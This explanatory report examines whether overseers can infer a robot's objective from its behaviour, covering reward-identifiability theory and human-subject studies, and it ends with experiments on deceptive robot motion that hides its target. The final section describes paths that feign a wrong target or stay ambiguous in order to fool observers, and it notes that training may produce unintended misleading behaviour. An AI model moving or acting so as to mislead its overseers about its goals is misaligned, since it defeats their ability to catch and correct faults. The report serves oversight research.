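| Start to kitchen | −3 | 2 |
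| Kitchen to table | 10 | 0 |
| Total through the hall | 8 | 4 |
| Total through the kitchen | 6 | 2 |

Under objective A, the robot is rewarded for reaching the table and penalised slightly more for going through the kitchen than the hall. Objective B rewards it for entering the kitchen and heavily penalises it for entering the hall. Yet under both objectives, going through the hall is worth 2 units more than going through the kitchen. Whichever objective it had, a perfect robot would always go through the hall, and a noisy one with λ at 1 would do so 88% of the time.

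Objective B comes from objective A by potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. In the example, Φ is 4 at the start, 10 in the kitchen, and 0 in the hall and at the table. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the idea to Ng and colleagues (1999).

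On the route through the kitchen, the first step adds γΦ(kitchen) − Φ(start). The second adds γΦ(table) − Φ(kitchen), multiplied by γ because it comes one step later. The kitchen terms cancel, leaving γ²Φ(table) − Φ(start). The hall terms cancel in the same way, so both totals fall by 4 and the choice stays the same. The same holds for routes of any length if the potential is zero wherever the task ends.

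Cao and colleagues prove that, for any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with those values. They also give a simple explanation. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

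More data doesn't help, because this argument already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about data from expert behaviour, however rich. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, which matters for robots because their joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

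An observer can always force a single answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this with a normalisation, a convention that picks one reward function to represent all those that fit the behaviour. The choice is only a convention, so it doesn't show which objective the robot really has. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward function has a simple structure, such as being zero in most places. This is a claim about the robot's actual objective, and the observer needs some reason besides the behaviour to believe it.

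### What the robot never does

A perfect robot's behaviour also reveals very little about the rewards in places it never visits. Suppose a detour to a side room containing a vase would reduce the robot's total reward for a delivery by 10 units. The robot stays away whether its objective subtracts 1,000 units for breaking the vase, ignores the vase, or adds 5 units for breaking it. The observer can rule out only a reward of more than 10, since the robot would then have made the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly, as long as they never make it worthwhile to go there.

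A noisy robot would eventually try everything, so in theory an overseer could learn whether its objective penalises going near the vase. If λ is 1, a robot that ignores the vase will enter the side room about once in 22,000 trips. A robot with a penalty of 5 for going near the vase will enter about once in 3.3 million. The overseer would have to watch tens of thousands of deliveries to tell these robots apart, and the vase might be broken during that time.

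Data from other robots may fill some of the gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from several agents with different rewards in the same environment, so each agent need not visit every state as long as others do. The method relies on all their rewards being combinations of a few shared components. An overseer could therefore learn something about the first robot by watching a second one that works in the side room, but only if she had good reason to think that their objectives were related.

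### Changing the surroundings

The overseer could instead move the vase into the robot's way. Amin and Singh worked out what an observer can learn by choosing the environments herself. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which remains after every possible test, from experimental ambiguity, which remains only because the observer hasn't yet tried the right environment. An example of representational ambiguity is that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled.

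An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x illustrates experimental ambiguity. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may give a smaller reward. An experimenter can tell which is true by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent goes to y when it can reach y in four steps or fewer and x would take 11 or more. This shows that y is rewarding and gives information about how its reward compares with x's.

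Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment can estimate an agent's rewards in few rounds of tests. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and eliminates half the candidates each time until she has found the best and worst states. She then offers a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 1,000 states, this takes about 10 rounds to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to estimate every other state's reward to within a hundredth of the full range.

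No overseer has that much control, since it would require making any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, where the largest reward is 10. Even for the best method that used a single layout, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They prove that if this experimenter repeatedly chooses the most informative layout, she needs only slightly more tests than the best possible strategy would.

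Cao and colleagues show that an agent's policies in two environments can be enough to determine its reward function up to an added constant. The second environment helps because a change to the reward function that leaves the policy the same in one environment may alter it in the other. The two policies are enough if adding a constant is the only change that leaves both the same. With 100 states and four actions, the observer has 400 equations for 200 unknowns, so this condition will often hold. The two environments can differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor.

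Both kinds of change can separate objectives A and B. Suppose the robot gets its first-step rewards for turning, left for the hall and right for the kitchen, and somebody swaps the two rooms. Turning left is still better under objective A, by 8 units to 6, but turning right is now better under objective B, by 11 to −5. If the robot gets the rewards for entering the rooms instead, swapping them doesn't separate the objectives, because potential shaping cancels in every layout. But if the robot's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the hall is still better under objective A, by 4 to 2, while the kitchen is better under objective B, by 2 to 0.

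An overseer might not be able to change how a robot discounts future rewards, but a deadline can help in a similar way. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment is enough if the robot works to a fixed deadline, the overseer knows the reward for the final state, the other rewards don't change over time, and the robot can reach enough different places by enough different routes. The overseer can then infer the other rewards from how the robot's behaviour changes as time runs out.

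These proofs assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in her estimates of the policies can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. There may also be no reward function that fits both policies, which would mean that either the robot's objective changed between the environments or the observer's model of how it chooses actions is wrong.

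The most recent results deal with limited data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a lab that can easily change the position, weight or friction of objects but has to pay for each demonstration. The paper's method first tries every available environment, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in other environments. When someone uses the inferred reward function to choose actions in any of the available environments, the loss from its errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are.

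In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows every feature the reward depends on and how random the demonstrator is. If nobody listed the vase as a feature, choosing better environments would not reveal how much the robot cares about it. Some error can also remain in environments unlike any of those available, however many demonstrations the observer sees.

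Varied environments help only if they force the robot to make a revealing choice. In the simulated navigation task of *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), inferences about agents' motivations from their behaviour were almost perfect, but fewer than half of the inferences about their belief systems were correct. Agents could behave neutrally indefinitely, so nothing forced them to reveal their belief systems. The researchers suggest having agents compete or negotiate to make neutrality harder to maintain.

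### Which ambiguities matter

The observer doesn't always need the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to her question. If she only wants to know which route the tray robot will take tomorrow in the same building, either objective A or objective B will do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise aims for a reward that preserves how the agents respond to each other, rather than the exact one.

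In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which questions an observer can answer if she knows a robot's whole policy in one environment. The table summarises their results for a perfect robot that takes each of its equally good options some of the time, and for a noisy robot when the observer knows the kind and degree of noise.

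| Question | Perfect robot | Noisy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are best here? | Yes | Yes |
| How does the objective rank all the ways of behaving here? | No | Yes |
| Which actions would be best if actions had different effects? | No | No |
| Which actions would be best with a different discount factor? | No | No |

An overseer should worry most about the third question. Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a counter, for a reward of 0.5, or slide it, with a 10% chance that the cup falls. One possible objective gives 1 if the cup stays on the counter and −1 if it falls. Another gives 0 if the cup stays and 8 if it falls. Sliding earns an average of 0.8 under either objective, so the robot slides the cup in both cases.

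If the counter gets wet and half the cups fall, sliding averages 0 under the first objective and 4 under the second. The first robot starts carrying cups, while the second keeps sliding them because its objective rewards broken cups. An observer could not have told the two robots apart by how often they slid cups on the dry counter.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes in this way, data from one environment puts no limit on the average reward of any action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. Skalse and Abate show that after even a tiny change in those probabilities, some reward function that fits the data will be as wrong as possible on their scale. These results describe worst cases. Most observers would dismiss the possibility that a robot's goal is to smash cups. They would usually be right, but they would be relying on a belief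 about which goals robots are likely to have.

### If the agent may be irrational

So far, the observer has known how the robot turns its objective into behaviour, whether the robot does this perfectly or with a known kind of noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about programs that infer what people want, but its proofs also apply to robots. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p.

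Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, any objective is consistent with anything the robot does.

A less artificial example is a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R. Under objective A, the hall is worth 8 and the kitchen 6, so the maximiser chooses the hall. For the minimiser, the values are −8 and −6, and it also chooses the hall because −8 is lower. The two agents behave identically in every environment, so an overseer cannot tell them apart by moving walls or swapping rooms.

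It may seem obvious that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Flipping both signs adds very little to a program, so the minimiser of −R is about as simple as the maximiser of R. The simplest explanations also include some absurd ones:

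- The agent has no preferences and follows its policy regardless.
- It gets a reward for each action that the policy prescribes, and greedily takes whatever pays most at that moment.
- It gets a penalty for each of those actions, and greedily takes whatever pays least.

All three are simple because a short program can build each of them from the policy. Any correct explanation also has to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than they are.

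Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than these, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main evidence is that people's biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes. The argument is weaker for robots, because the true explanation of a robot's behaviour may be very simple if its planning program is short. But the proofs don't depend on the conjecture, and simplicity still wouldn't separate the true explanation from its mirror image.

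Maximising R and minimising −R are equivalent descriptions for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters when somebody uses the inferred reward function for another purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about a program that infers −R from a person's behaviour and then competently maximises it, doing the opposite of what the person wants. The difference also matters to an overseer deciding how to repair a robot that spills drinks, because a better planner will help if the robot plans badly but not if its objective doesn't penalise spills.

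### What an observer can assume about a machine

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree, despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. The principle of rational action that infants seem to use is one example. The theorem therefore allows an observer with such assumptions to infer an objective from behaviour, but she can't learn all of the assumptions from that behaviour.

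Whether these assumptions hold for a robot depends on how engineers made it. If they wrote its planner, they know from the code that it maximises its reward function instead of minimising it. But the code usually contains the reward function too, so they don't need to infer it from motion. If the robot learned its policy, its training gives some reason to think that it pursues an objective that earned high reward during training, but many different objectives may have earned equally high reward.

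Assumptions about what an agent is likely to want are even less reliable for robots than for people. Hardly anybody wants cups to smash, so an observer who sees a person slide a cup can safely ignore that possibility. But a programmer who leaves out a minus sign can easily build a robot with that objective. An overseer who rules out objectives because they seem bizarre will miss some of the faults she is supposed to catch.

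Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system chooses optimally, that the observer can see the utility it is trying to maximise, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its present environment. Even under these very strong assumptions, the system's behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because the observer doesn't know what it believes about cause and effect.

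Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Someone then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that match all the earlier data but favour different treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI might prefer one treatment by as much as 0.8 or the other by as much as 0.4. In other cases, the data rule out some decisions, which would be a useful guarantee if those were the dangerous ones.

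The same problem arises when an overseer knows that a robot's objective is sound. The robot may slide a cup across a wet counter because it wrongly believes that water doesn't make cups slip, even though its predictions about dry counters have always been correct.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct model of how a robot chooses its actions doesn't guarantee that an observer will infer a nearly correct objective. If she assumes that the robot acts optimally, her inference is guaranteed to identify the right optimal policies only if the robot does act optimally.

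Models that allow for noise do better. An observer might assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If she then misjudges how random the robot is, her error only multiplies all the inferred rewards by a positive number, which doesn't change how they rank different ways of behaving. Any other error in the model can change the ranking. But if she only needs to know which actions are best, the model also works for any robot that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

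These models can lead to wrong inferences if the observer is mistaken about where actions lead or how the robot discounts the future. Suppose a robot could spend 1 unit of effort now to prevent a spill ten steps later, and it doesn't. An observer who thinks the robot's discount factor γ is 0.9 will conclude that its penalty for a spill is below 2.9. If γ is actually 0.8, the penalty could be as high as 9.3. The observer may then decide that the robot cares too little about spills when the problem is that it is too short-sighted.

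Small errors in estimating the policy can also lead an observer to the wrong objective. Skalse and Abate prove that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, nearly identical policies can come from opposite objectives. For example, a robot with λ at 1 that prefers the left-hand of two bottles by 0.01 units will choose it 50.25% of the time, while a robot with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need to see about 160,000 choices to be fairly sure which preference the robot had. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions that are close to zero everywhere, which few real agents are likely to have.

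Villin and colleagues' result is more encouraging. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as their model assumes, the additional loss is proportional to how far its behaviour falls short of the best under that model. They measure loss by how much worse the resulting behaviour is, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward function is close to the true one. An observer may therefore be able to predict a robot's behaviour fairly well in the environments she has studied without identifying its objective.

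The shape of the discounting matters as well as the rate. The standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that instead divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. A gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it may buy the membership. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home.

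"Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting" proves that the behaviour of agents that don't discount exponentially generally leaves their reward function too ambiguous to work out the best policy for an agent that does. The result covers agents that count every reward up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore later ones, as some robot planners do. A robot that plans ten steps ahead will do nothing about a spill 11 steps away, however large its penalty for spills.

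## Can people tell what a robot is optimising by watching it?

Even an observer who knows a robot's whole policy may be unable to infer its objective. People usually see much less, often only a few clips. Some researchers ask people to name an agent's priorities after watching it, and others ask them to predict what it will do in a new situation. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated agents and participants recruited online, who had only minutes to learn about an agent. An overseer who works beside a real robot for months might learn more.

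### Predicting a car's choices

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the driving study mentioned earlier, in which a simulated car conveyed its driving style by merging close to other traffic. The car's objective weighed its distance from one other vehicle against acceleration, changes of speed, turning and progress towards its goal. Online participants watched the car in a series of situations. Then, for each of six new situations, they chose which of four paths best matched the car's style, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

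Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained that many points for a right answer and lost that many for a wrong one, so somebody who always guessed with a confidence of 4 would average −2. The researchers reported these scores instead of percentages, which makes it hard to say how often people were right.

A program that reasoned perfectly would have needed only one example. The researchers found a situation in which every other objective they considered would have produced a path slightly different from the car's, so that one example ruled them all out. People could not use such small differences. People did better when the researchers chose several examples on the assumption that an observer rejects an objective only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

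People's scores depended much more on whether they had seen each kind of manoeuvre than on how many examples they had seen. The correlation between the number of examples and scores was only 0.03, though the sets also differed in how the researchers had chosen them. When the car merged, for instance, it could speed up and go in front of the other vehicle or slow down and go behind it, depending on the situation. People who had seen only one of these manoeuvres tended to think the car would always choose it. When the right answer was the other one, they did worse than people who had seen neither.

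Huang and colleagues turned this pattern into a measure of how many helpful examples people had seen. Each example of the manoeuvre in the test question counted as plus one. If people had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, each example of that counted as minus one. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores.

The researchers devised the measure after looking at the results, so they ran another experiment to test whether covering every manoeuvre helps. Scores rose, but the improvement could have been chance (p = 0.07). People who saw well-chosen examples of every manoeuvre did better than people who saw eight situations picked at random, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The benefit of coverage is therefore less certain than it would seem from the correlation of 0.83.

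The finding means that an overseer can watch a robot for a long time and still misjudge its goals if the situations are all alike. Someone who has watched a delivery robot wait for people in a quiet corridor for a year may be sure that it always waits. If its objective also penalises lateness, it may push past people on a busy day.

### Choosing revealing examples

Suppose a delivery robot's objective penalises crossing mud as much as taking three extra steps. If an observer sees the robot take a two-step detour to avoid mud, she can infer that the penalty is at least two steps, but not whether it is three or thirty. If the robot later crosses mud instead of taking a four-step detour, she can infer that the penalty is at most four steps.

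*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) used this idea to choose demonstrations. The software estimated what a person would expect after each demonstration, then showed one that contradicted those expectations as informatively as possible. The researchers tested it on 216 online participants, using simulated robots in three simple grid games. They told participants which features affected the reward, but participants had to infer from five or seven demonstrations how much each feature mattered. Participants then had to work out the robot's best path in new grids. Because they gave a whole path instead of choosing from a list, there is no simple guessing rate to compare with their scores.

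Participants found the best path in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. A test was easy if most of the objectives a participant might still have in mind would lead to the correct path. People could often pass an easy test without knowing the robot's exact trade-offs, so the 86% is weak evidence that they had worked them out. The hard tests depended much more on the exact trade-offs, and people failed most of them.

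The surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. They made no reliable difference overall, and participants found them more effort to understand. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

### Inferring rewards or copying patterns

The people who expected the car always to merge in front may have just remembered what it did last time and expected the same again, without thinking about its objective. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, investigated whether people predict an agent's actions by reasoning about its objective or by expecting it to repeat what it did before. They showed 147 online participants a policy summary, a short selection of clips or states meant to show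 how an agent behaves. Participants then predicted nine more of the agent's actions and explained how they had decided.

One agent chose among four drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient, and participants saw the patient's test results as bar charts. Most participants (78%) said they had looked for similar charts in the summary, and only one described reasoning about what the treatment was for. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with a summary designed for copying patterns and 33% with one designed for inferring rewards. Guessing would have scored 25%.

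The other agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each colour. 27% of participants described reasoning about rewards, such as working out that the agent was trying to reach a blue square. Another 15% described copying patterns, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Average accuracy was 37% or 38%, depending on the summary, compared with 20% for guessing. The 20 people who reasoned about rewards averaged 66%, while the 11 who copied patterns averaged 27%.

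Lage and colleagues did not assign people to either method, so those 20 may simply have paid more attention. Still, it makes sense that copying would fail when a new situation does not resemble an old one. The researchers suspect that people copy more in unfamiliar settings, as most participants did with the medical charts. If so, an overseer who does not understand the process a robot is part of may learn the robot's habits but not their purpose.

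Some participants reasoned about the wrong features. A few thought the agent in the grid was trying to reach the centre of the screen, even though the researchers had told them it responded only to colour.

### Naming priorities from clips

A person might predict a robot's behaviour well without being able to say which goal it prioritises. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people about priorities directly. They trained simulated cars with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of these behaviours, 127 online participants said which one the car prioritised or that it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

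Some participants watched clips picked at random from a car's driving. Others watched clips selected to show the moments when the car's choice most affected its expected reward. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Viewers of the random clips judged that car's priorities correctly 18% of the time, and viewers of the selected clips 26%.

Both figures are below the guessing rate. Viewers may have thought the car was rewarded more for changing lanes than for going fast, because a fast car has to change lanes to overtake. The researchers presented this car as a hard case because the two rewards were close, so these figures probably understate how well people judge priorities in general.

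Two more groups saw bar charts of the agent's own value estimates, a method called reward decomposition. For each action the car could take, a chart showed how much reward of each kind the software predicted. The car chose its actions by adding up these estimates, so the charts showed the basis for its choices. Judgements about the fast car were correct 44% of the time with charts for randomly picked moments and 55% of the time with charts for selected moments. These groups saw still pictures instead of videos, so the people who judged the car most accurately had not seen it move.

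Septon and colleagues also tested 159 online participants on agents playing Pac-Man. Both the charts and the selected clips reliably improved accuracy overall, whereas selecting clips had made no reliable difference in the highway test. One agent slightly preferred eating ghosts to ordinary pills. Only 12% of people who watched ordinary clips recognised this, compared with 30% of those who watched selected ones. Even with charts for selected moments, only 31% recognised it, slightly below the one-third expected from guessing.

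Ordinary clips show what an agent did but not the alternatives it rejected. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), Amitai, Septon and Amir made clips that show both. Their software forces a simulated car to take its second-choice action, lets it carry on as usual from there, and displays the result beside what the car actually did. If the car's second choice was to stay behind a slow vehicle, for example, the viewer can see how much speed it would have lost.

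In one experiment, 115 online participants judged which priority came first. Their judgements were correct 31% of the time with clips alone, 42% with clips and the alternative outcome, 45% with bar charts, and 64% with both additions. Amitai and colleagues describe 42% and 45% as better than random, so the chance of guessing correctly was presumably a third, as in the earlier experiment. A second experiment with 49 online participants had similar results, with 40% correct for the alternative outcomes, 48% for the charts and 63% for both.

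These gains came from information that an overseer cannot get by watching the robot. Showing what a robot would have done after a different choice requires a simulator and a copy of the robot's policy. The bar charts work only if engineers have divided the reward into named parts, and the charts cannot show a priority that is missing from those parts.

### Telling different goals apart

People may find it easier to recognise an entirely different goal than to rank similar priorities. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed testing this by training agents in the same environment with reward functions that do not overlap. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) did so with Ms. Pac-Man, training one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one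 to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

They then gave 100 online participants four kinds of explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often people were right overall, how often they were right when they said they were confident or very confident, and how well they thought they had understood, on a scale of 1 to 5.

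| Explanation | Right answers | Right when confident | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 35% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 29% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Image showing what most influenced the next action | 23% | 24% | 3.23 |

Video was the most useful explanation, which is good evidence that people can learn something about an agent's goal from its movement when different goals lead to different behaviour. But accuracy varied a lot by goal. With video, people were right 69% of the time about the agent that ate pills and ghosts and 41% of the time about the one that ate dots, which they often mistook for the other.

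The agent trained to lose a life is the most relevant to safety, since its goal was the opposite of what a player would want. People who saw the video identified this goal in only 45 of 100 answers. In 28 they thought the agent was pursuing pills and ghosts, perhaps because running into a ghost looks much like chasing one, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. Participants chose from a list of four goals that included the correct one, which an overseer would not have.

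In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who were watching a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake, and asked them to describe its goals without giving them a list to choose from. One inference they recorded was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety. Falling through the ice would have stopped the agent from reaching the exit, so it had a reason to avoid the holes even without a separate reward for safety.

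An observer who makes this mistake may expect too much of a robot in other situations. If a robot avoids stairs only because a fall would stop it from finishing a delivery, its behaviour on the stairs is no reason to think it will be careful around a vase. Hilpert and colleagues also ran a larger study with 34 online participants and simulated service robots. They told participants the robots' rewards beforehand, so the study does not show whether people could have inferred them.

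### A test with a physical robot

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied 12 people in a room with a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people, but the demonstrations it had learned from neglected one of these priorities. Participants knew all four priorities and had to correct the arm by guiding it by hand through three new demonstrations.

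Each participant did this under three conditions. In one, they had no guidance. In another, they first watched the arm do the task using the objective it had learned. In the third, the robot named the priority it was uncertain about.

The researchers then used the demonstrations to train a new reward function and compared its quality with that of the old one. Watching the arm helped no more than having no guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality fell by 0.016 when people had watched the arm and by 0.018 when they had no guidance, but rose by 0.021 when the robot named the priority. People who had watched the arm often said they had emphasised the wrong priority in their demonstrations, whereas those who had heard the priority named overwhelmingly emphasised the right one.

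This tests what people can infer from motion only indirectly, because the researchers measured how well people taught the robot instead of asking them to name the fault. Much of the benefit of naming the priority came from the training method, which gave that priority extra weight. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer reliable. Participants also saw only one movement before each set of demonstrations, whereas an overseer would see many more.

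In other ways, the participants had an easier job than an overseer. They knew that the robot was bad at the task, had only four priorities to consider, and could see the arm up close. They still often misidentified the priority at fault, which suggests that the difficulties in the online experiments are not just due to simulated agents or inattentive participants.

### Feeling informed and being right

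Of Merker and colleagues' 12 participants, five preferred watching the robot and five preferred the explanation. One participant said that seeing the path the robot thought was best made its flaws easier to identify and correct. Watching may well have felt useful, but the demonstrations participants gave afterwards were no better on average.

The same gap appears in the online experiments. Towers and colleagues' participants rated their understanding almost as highly after reading a description of the agent's next action as after watching the video, but they were right only about half as often with the description. When they felt confident in an answer based on the description, they were right 28% of the time, barely better than guessing.

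In Amitai and colleagues' main experiment, people who saw only clips were right 31% of the time and had the highest average satisfaction, at 5.4 out of 7. People given the fullest explanation were right 64% of the time and averaged 5.29, though the difference in satisfaction was too small to be reliable. In the second experiment, 49 participants each tried three kinds of explanation. The clips with alternative outcomes led to the fewest right answers, but 28 people ranked them first. The combination led to the most right answers, but 26 people ranked it last, and one of them called it too confusing.

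*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to describe simulated agents' behaviour from a log of their observations, actions and rewards. Of 192 online participants, 75.5% preferred these descriptions to a summary made of video clips. Participants then had to match a summary to one of three videos. Those who read the descriptions were not reliably more accurate for any of the three agents than those who watched the clips, though they were reliably more confident for one agent.

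Some participants liked the descriptions because they explained why an agent had made an odd turn. But the language model had no access to the agent's policy, so it too inferred those reasons from behaviour. An overseer who reads such a summary may mistake the model's guess about the robot's objective for a fact.

People's confidence sometimes reflects how accurate they are. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell as the tests got harder. With Towers and colleagues' videos, people were right in 60% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31% of those they felt unconfident about. Confidence may be more trustworthy when people can look for evidence against their ideas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study in which eight people used an interactive system to explore an agent's behaviour and five watched clips that software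 had selected. Four of the five viewers correctly guessed what triggered one behaviour after two clips, compared with two of the eight who used the interactive system. But the viewers had trouble checking their guesses, and three became less confident because they could not find clips that would help. People who lost confidence while using the interactive system did so because they had seen something that didn't fit their guesses.

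The best way to test whether an overseer understands a robot's priorities is to have her predict what it will do in situations where different priorities would lead to different actions. Asking her how well she understands them would be quicker but much less reliable.

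## Can people tell when a robot's motion hides its target?

People misread some robots and simulated agents in the experiments on targets and priorities, even though those agents were not meant to hide anything. Other robots use deceptive motion, which leads an observer to believe that the robot is not heading for its actual target. Designers might want this to make a game more fun or to keep thieves from learning where a delivery is going, and training may also produce misleading behaviour that nobody intended. In experiments, researchers usually program the robot either to suggest another target or to keep its motion ambiguous for as long as possible.

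An overseer watching such a robot may name the wrong target, fail to notice that the robot is hiding something, or both. Noticing may be enough, because she can stop a robot that seems to be misleading her even if she doesn't know its real target.

### Seeing a misleading movement once

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) ran the fullest set of experiments, the seven studies in *Deceptive robot motion*. They began by asking six people and a professional animator how a robot should hide its target. In about two-thirds of the paths the six people proposed, the robot made an exaggerated approach to the wrong target before going to the right one.

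The researchers then tested whether such paths fool people. They kept the answers of 234 online participants, each of whom watched one clip of a dot moving towards one of two targets. The clip stopped near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the movement, and participants guessed the target and rated their confidence. The dot either went straight to its target or took one of three misleading paths, one designed by an amateur, one by the animator and one by software. All three misleading paths produced reliably more wrong answers than the direct path at every stopping point, except for the software's path near the end, where 65% of participants guessed correctly. The amateur's path was about as misleading near the end as earlier.

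Another 313 people saw a dot that suggested the wrong target, stayed ambiguous, or switched between suggesting one target and the other. Switching misled people least. Suggesting the wrong target misled them most, and made them less accurate as they saw more of the movement. An overseer who waited for more evidence in that case would have become surer of the wrong answer, although waiting usually improves the chance of being right.

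Accuracy for the ambiguous path stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many people said they were unsure, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the targets, even though it was moving straight down the middle. An overseer with the same false confidence might stop a robot, or leave it running, without evidence of where it was heading.

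Dragan and colleagues found the same when they showed 120 online participants a physical robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. The misleading reach again produced many more wrong answers than the direct one, but this time how late the clip stopped made no reliable difference. The people who were fooled were reasoning sensibly, using the principle of rational action. One of them wrote that the arm's first movement seemed inefficient "if the robot were reaching for the other bottle".

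Some people kept their first guess even after the arm turned towards its real target, and thought the hand was just adjusting before it grasped the bottle they had guessed. A few named the right bottle from the start, but they based their answer on mistaken beliefs about how the arm could swing, so their correct answers don't show that they recognized the deception.

These scenes had only two targets and no obstacles. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) used maps with obstacles and recruited 320 people for one online study and 240 for another. In the first study, the two most misleading kinds of path led people to guess wrong until about halfway. A third kind, which used the method from the robot-arm research, revealed its target after a quarter of the path, so results from one kind of concealment may not apply to another.

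The second study had four possible destinations, and participants also named the one they thought second most likely. For the most misleading path, counting these second guesses hardly improved the results, so an overseer who watched the two most likely destinations instead of one would have gained little.

### Trick or clumsiness?

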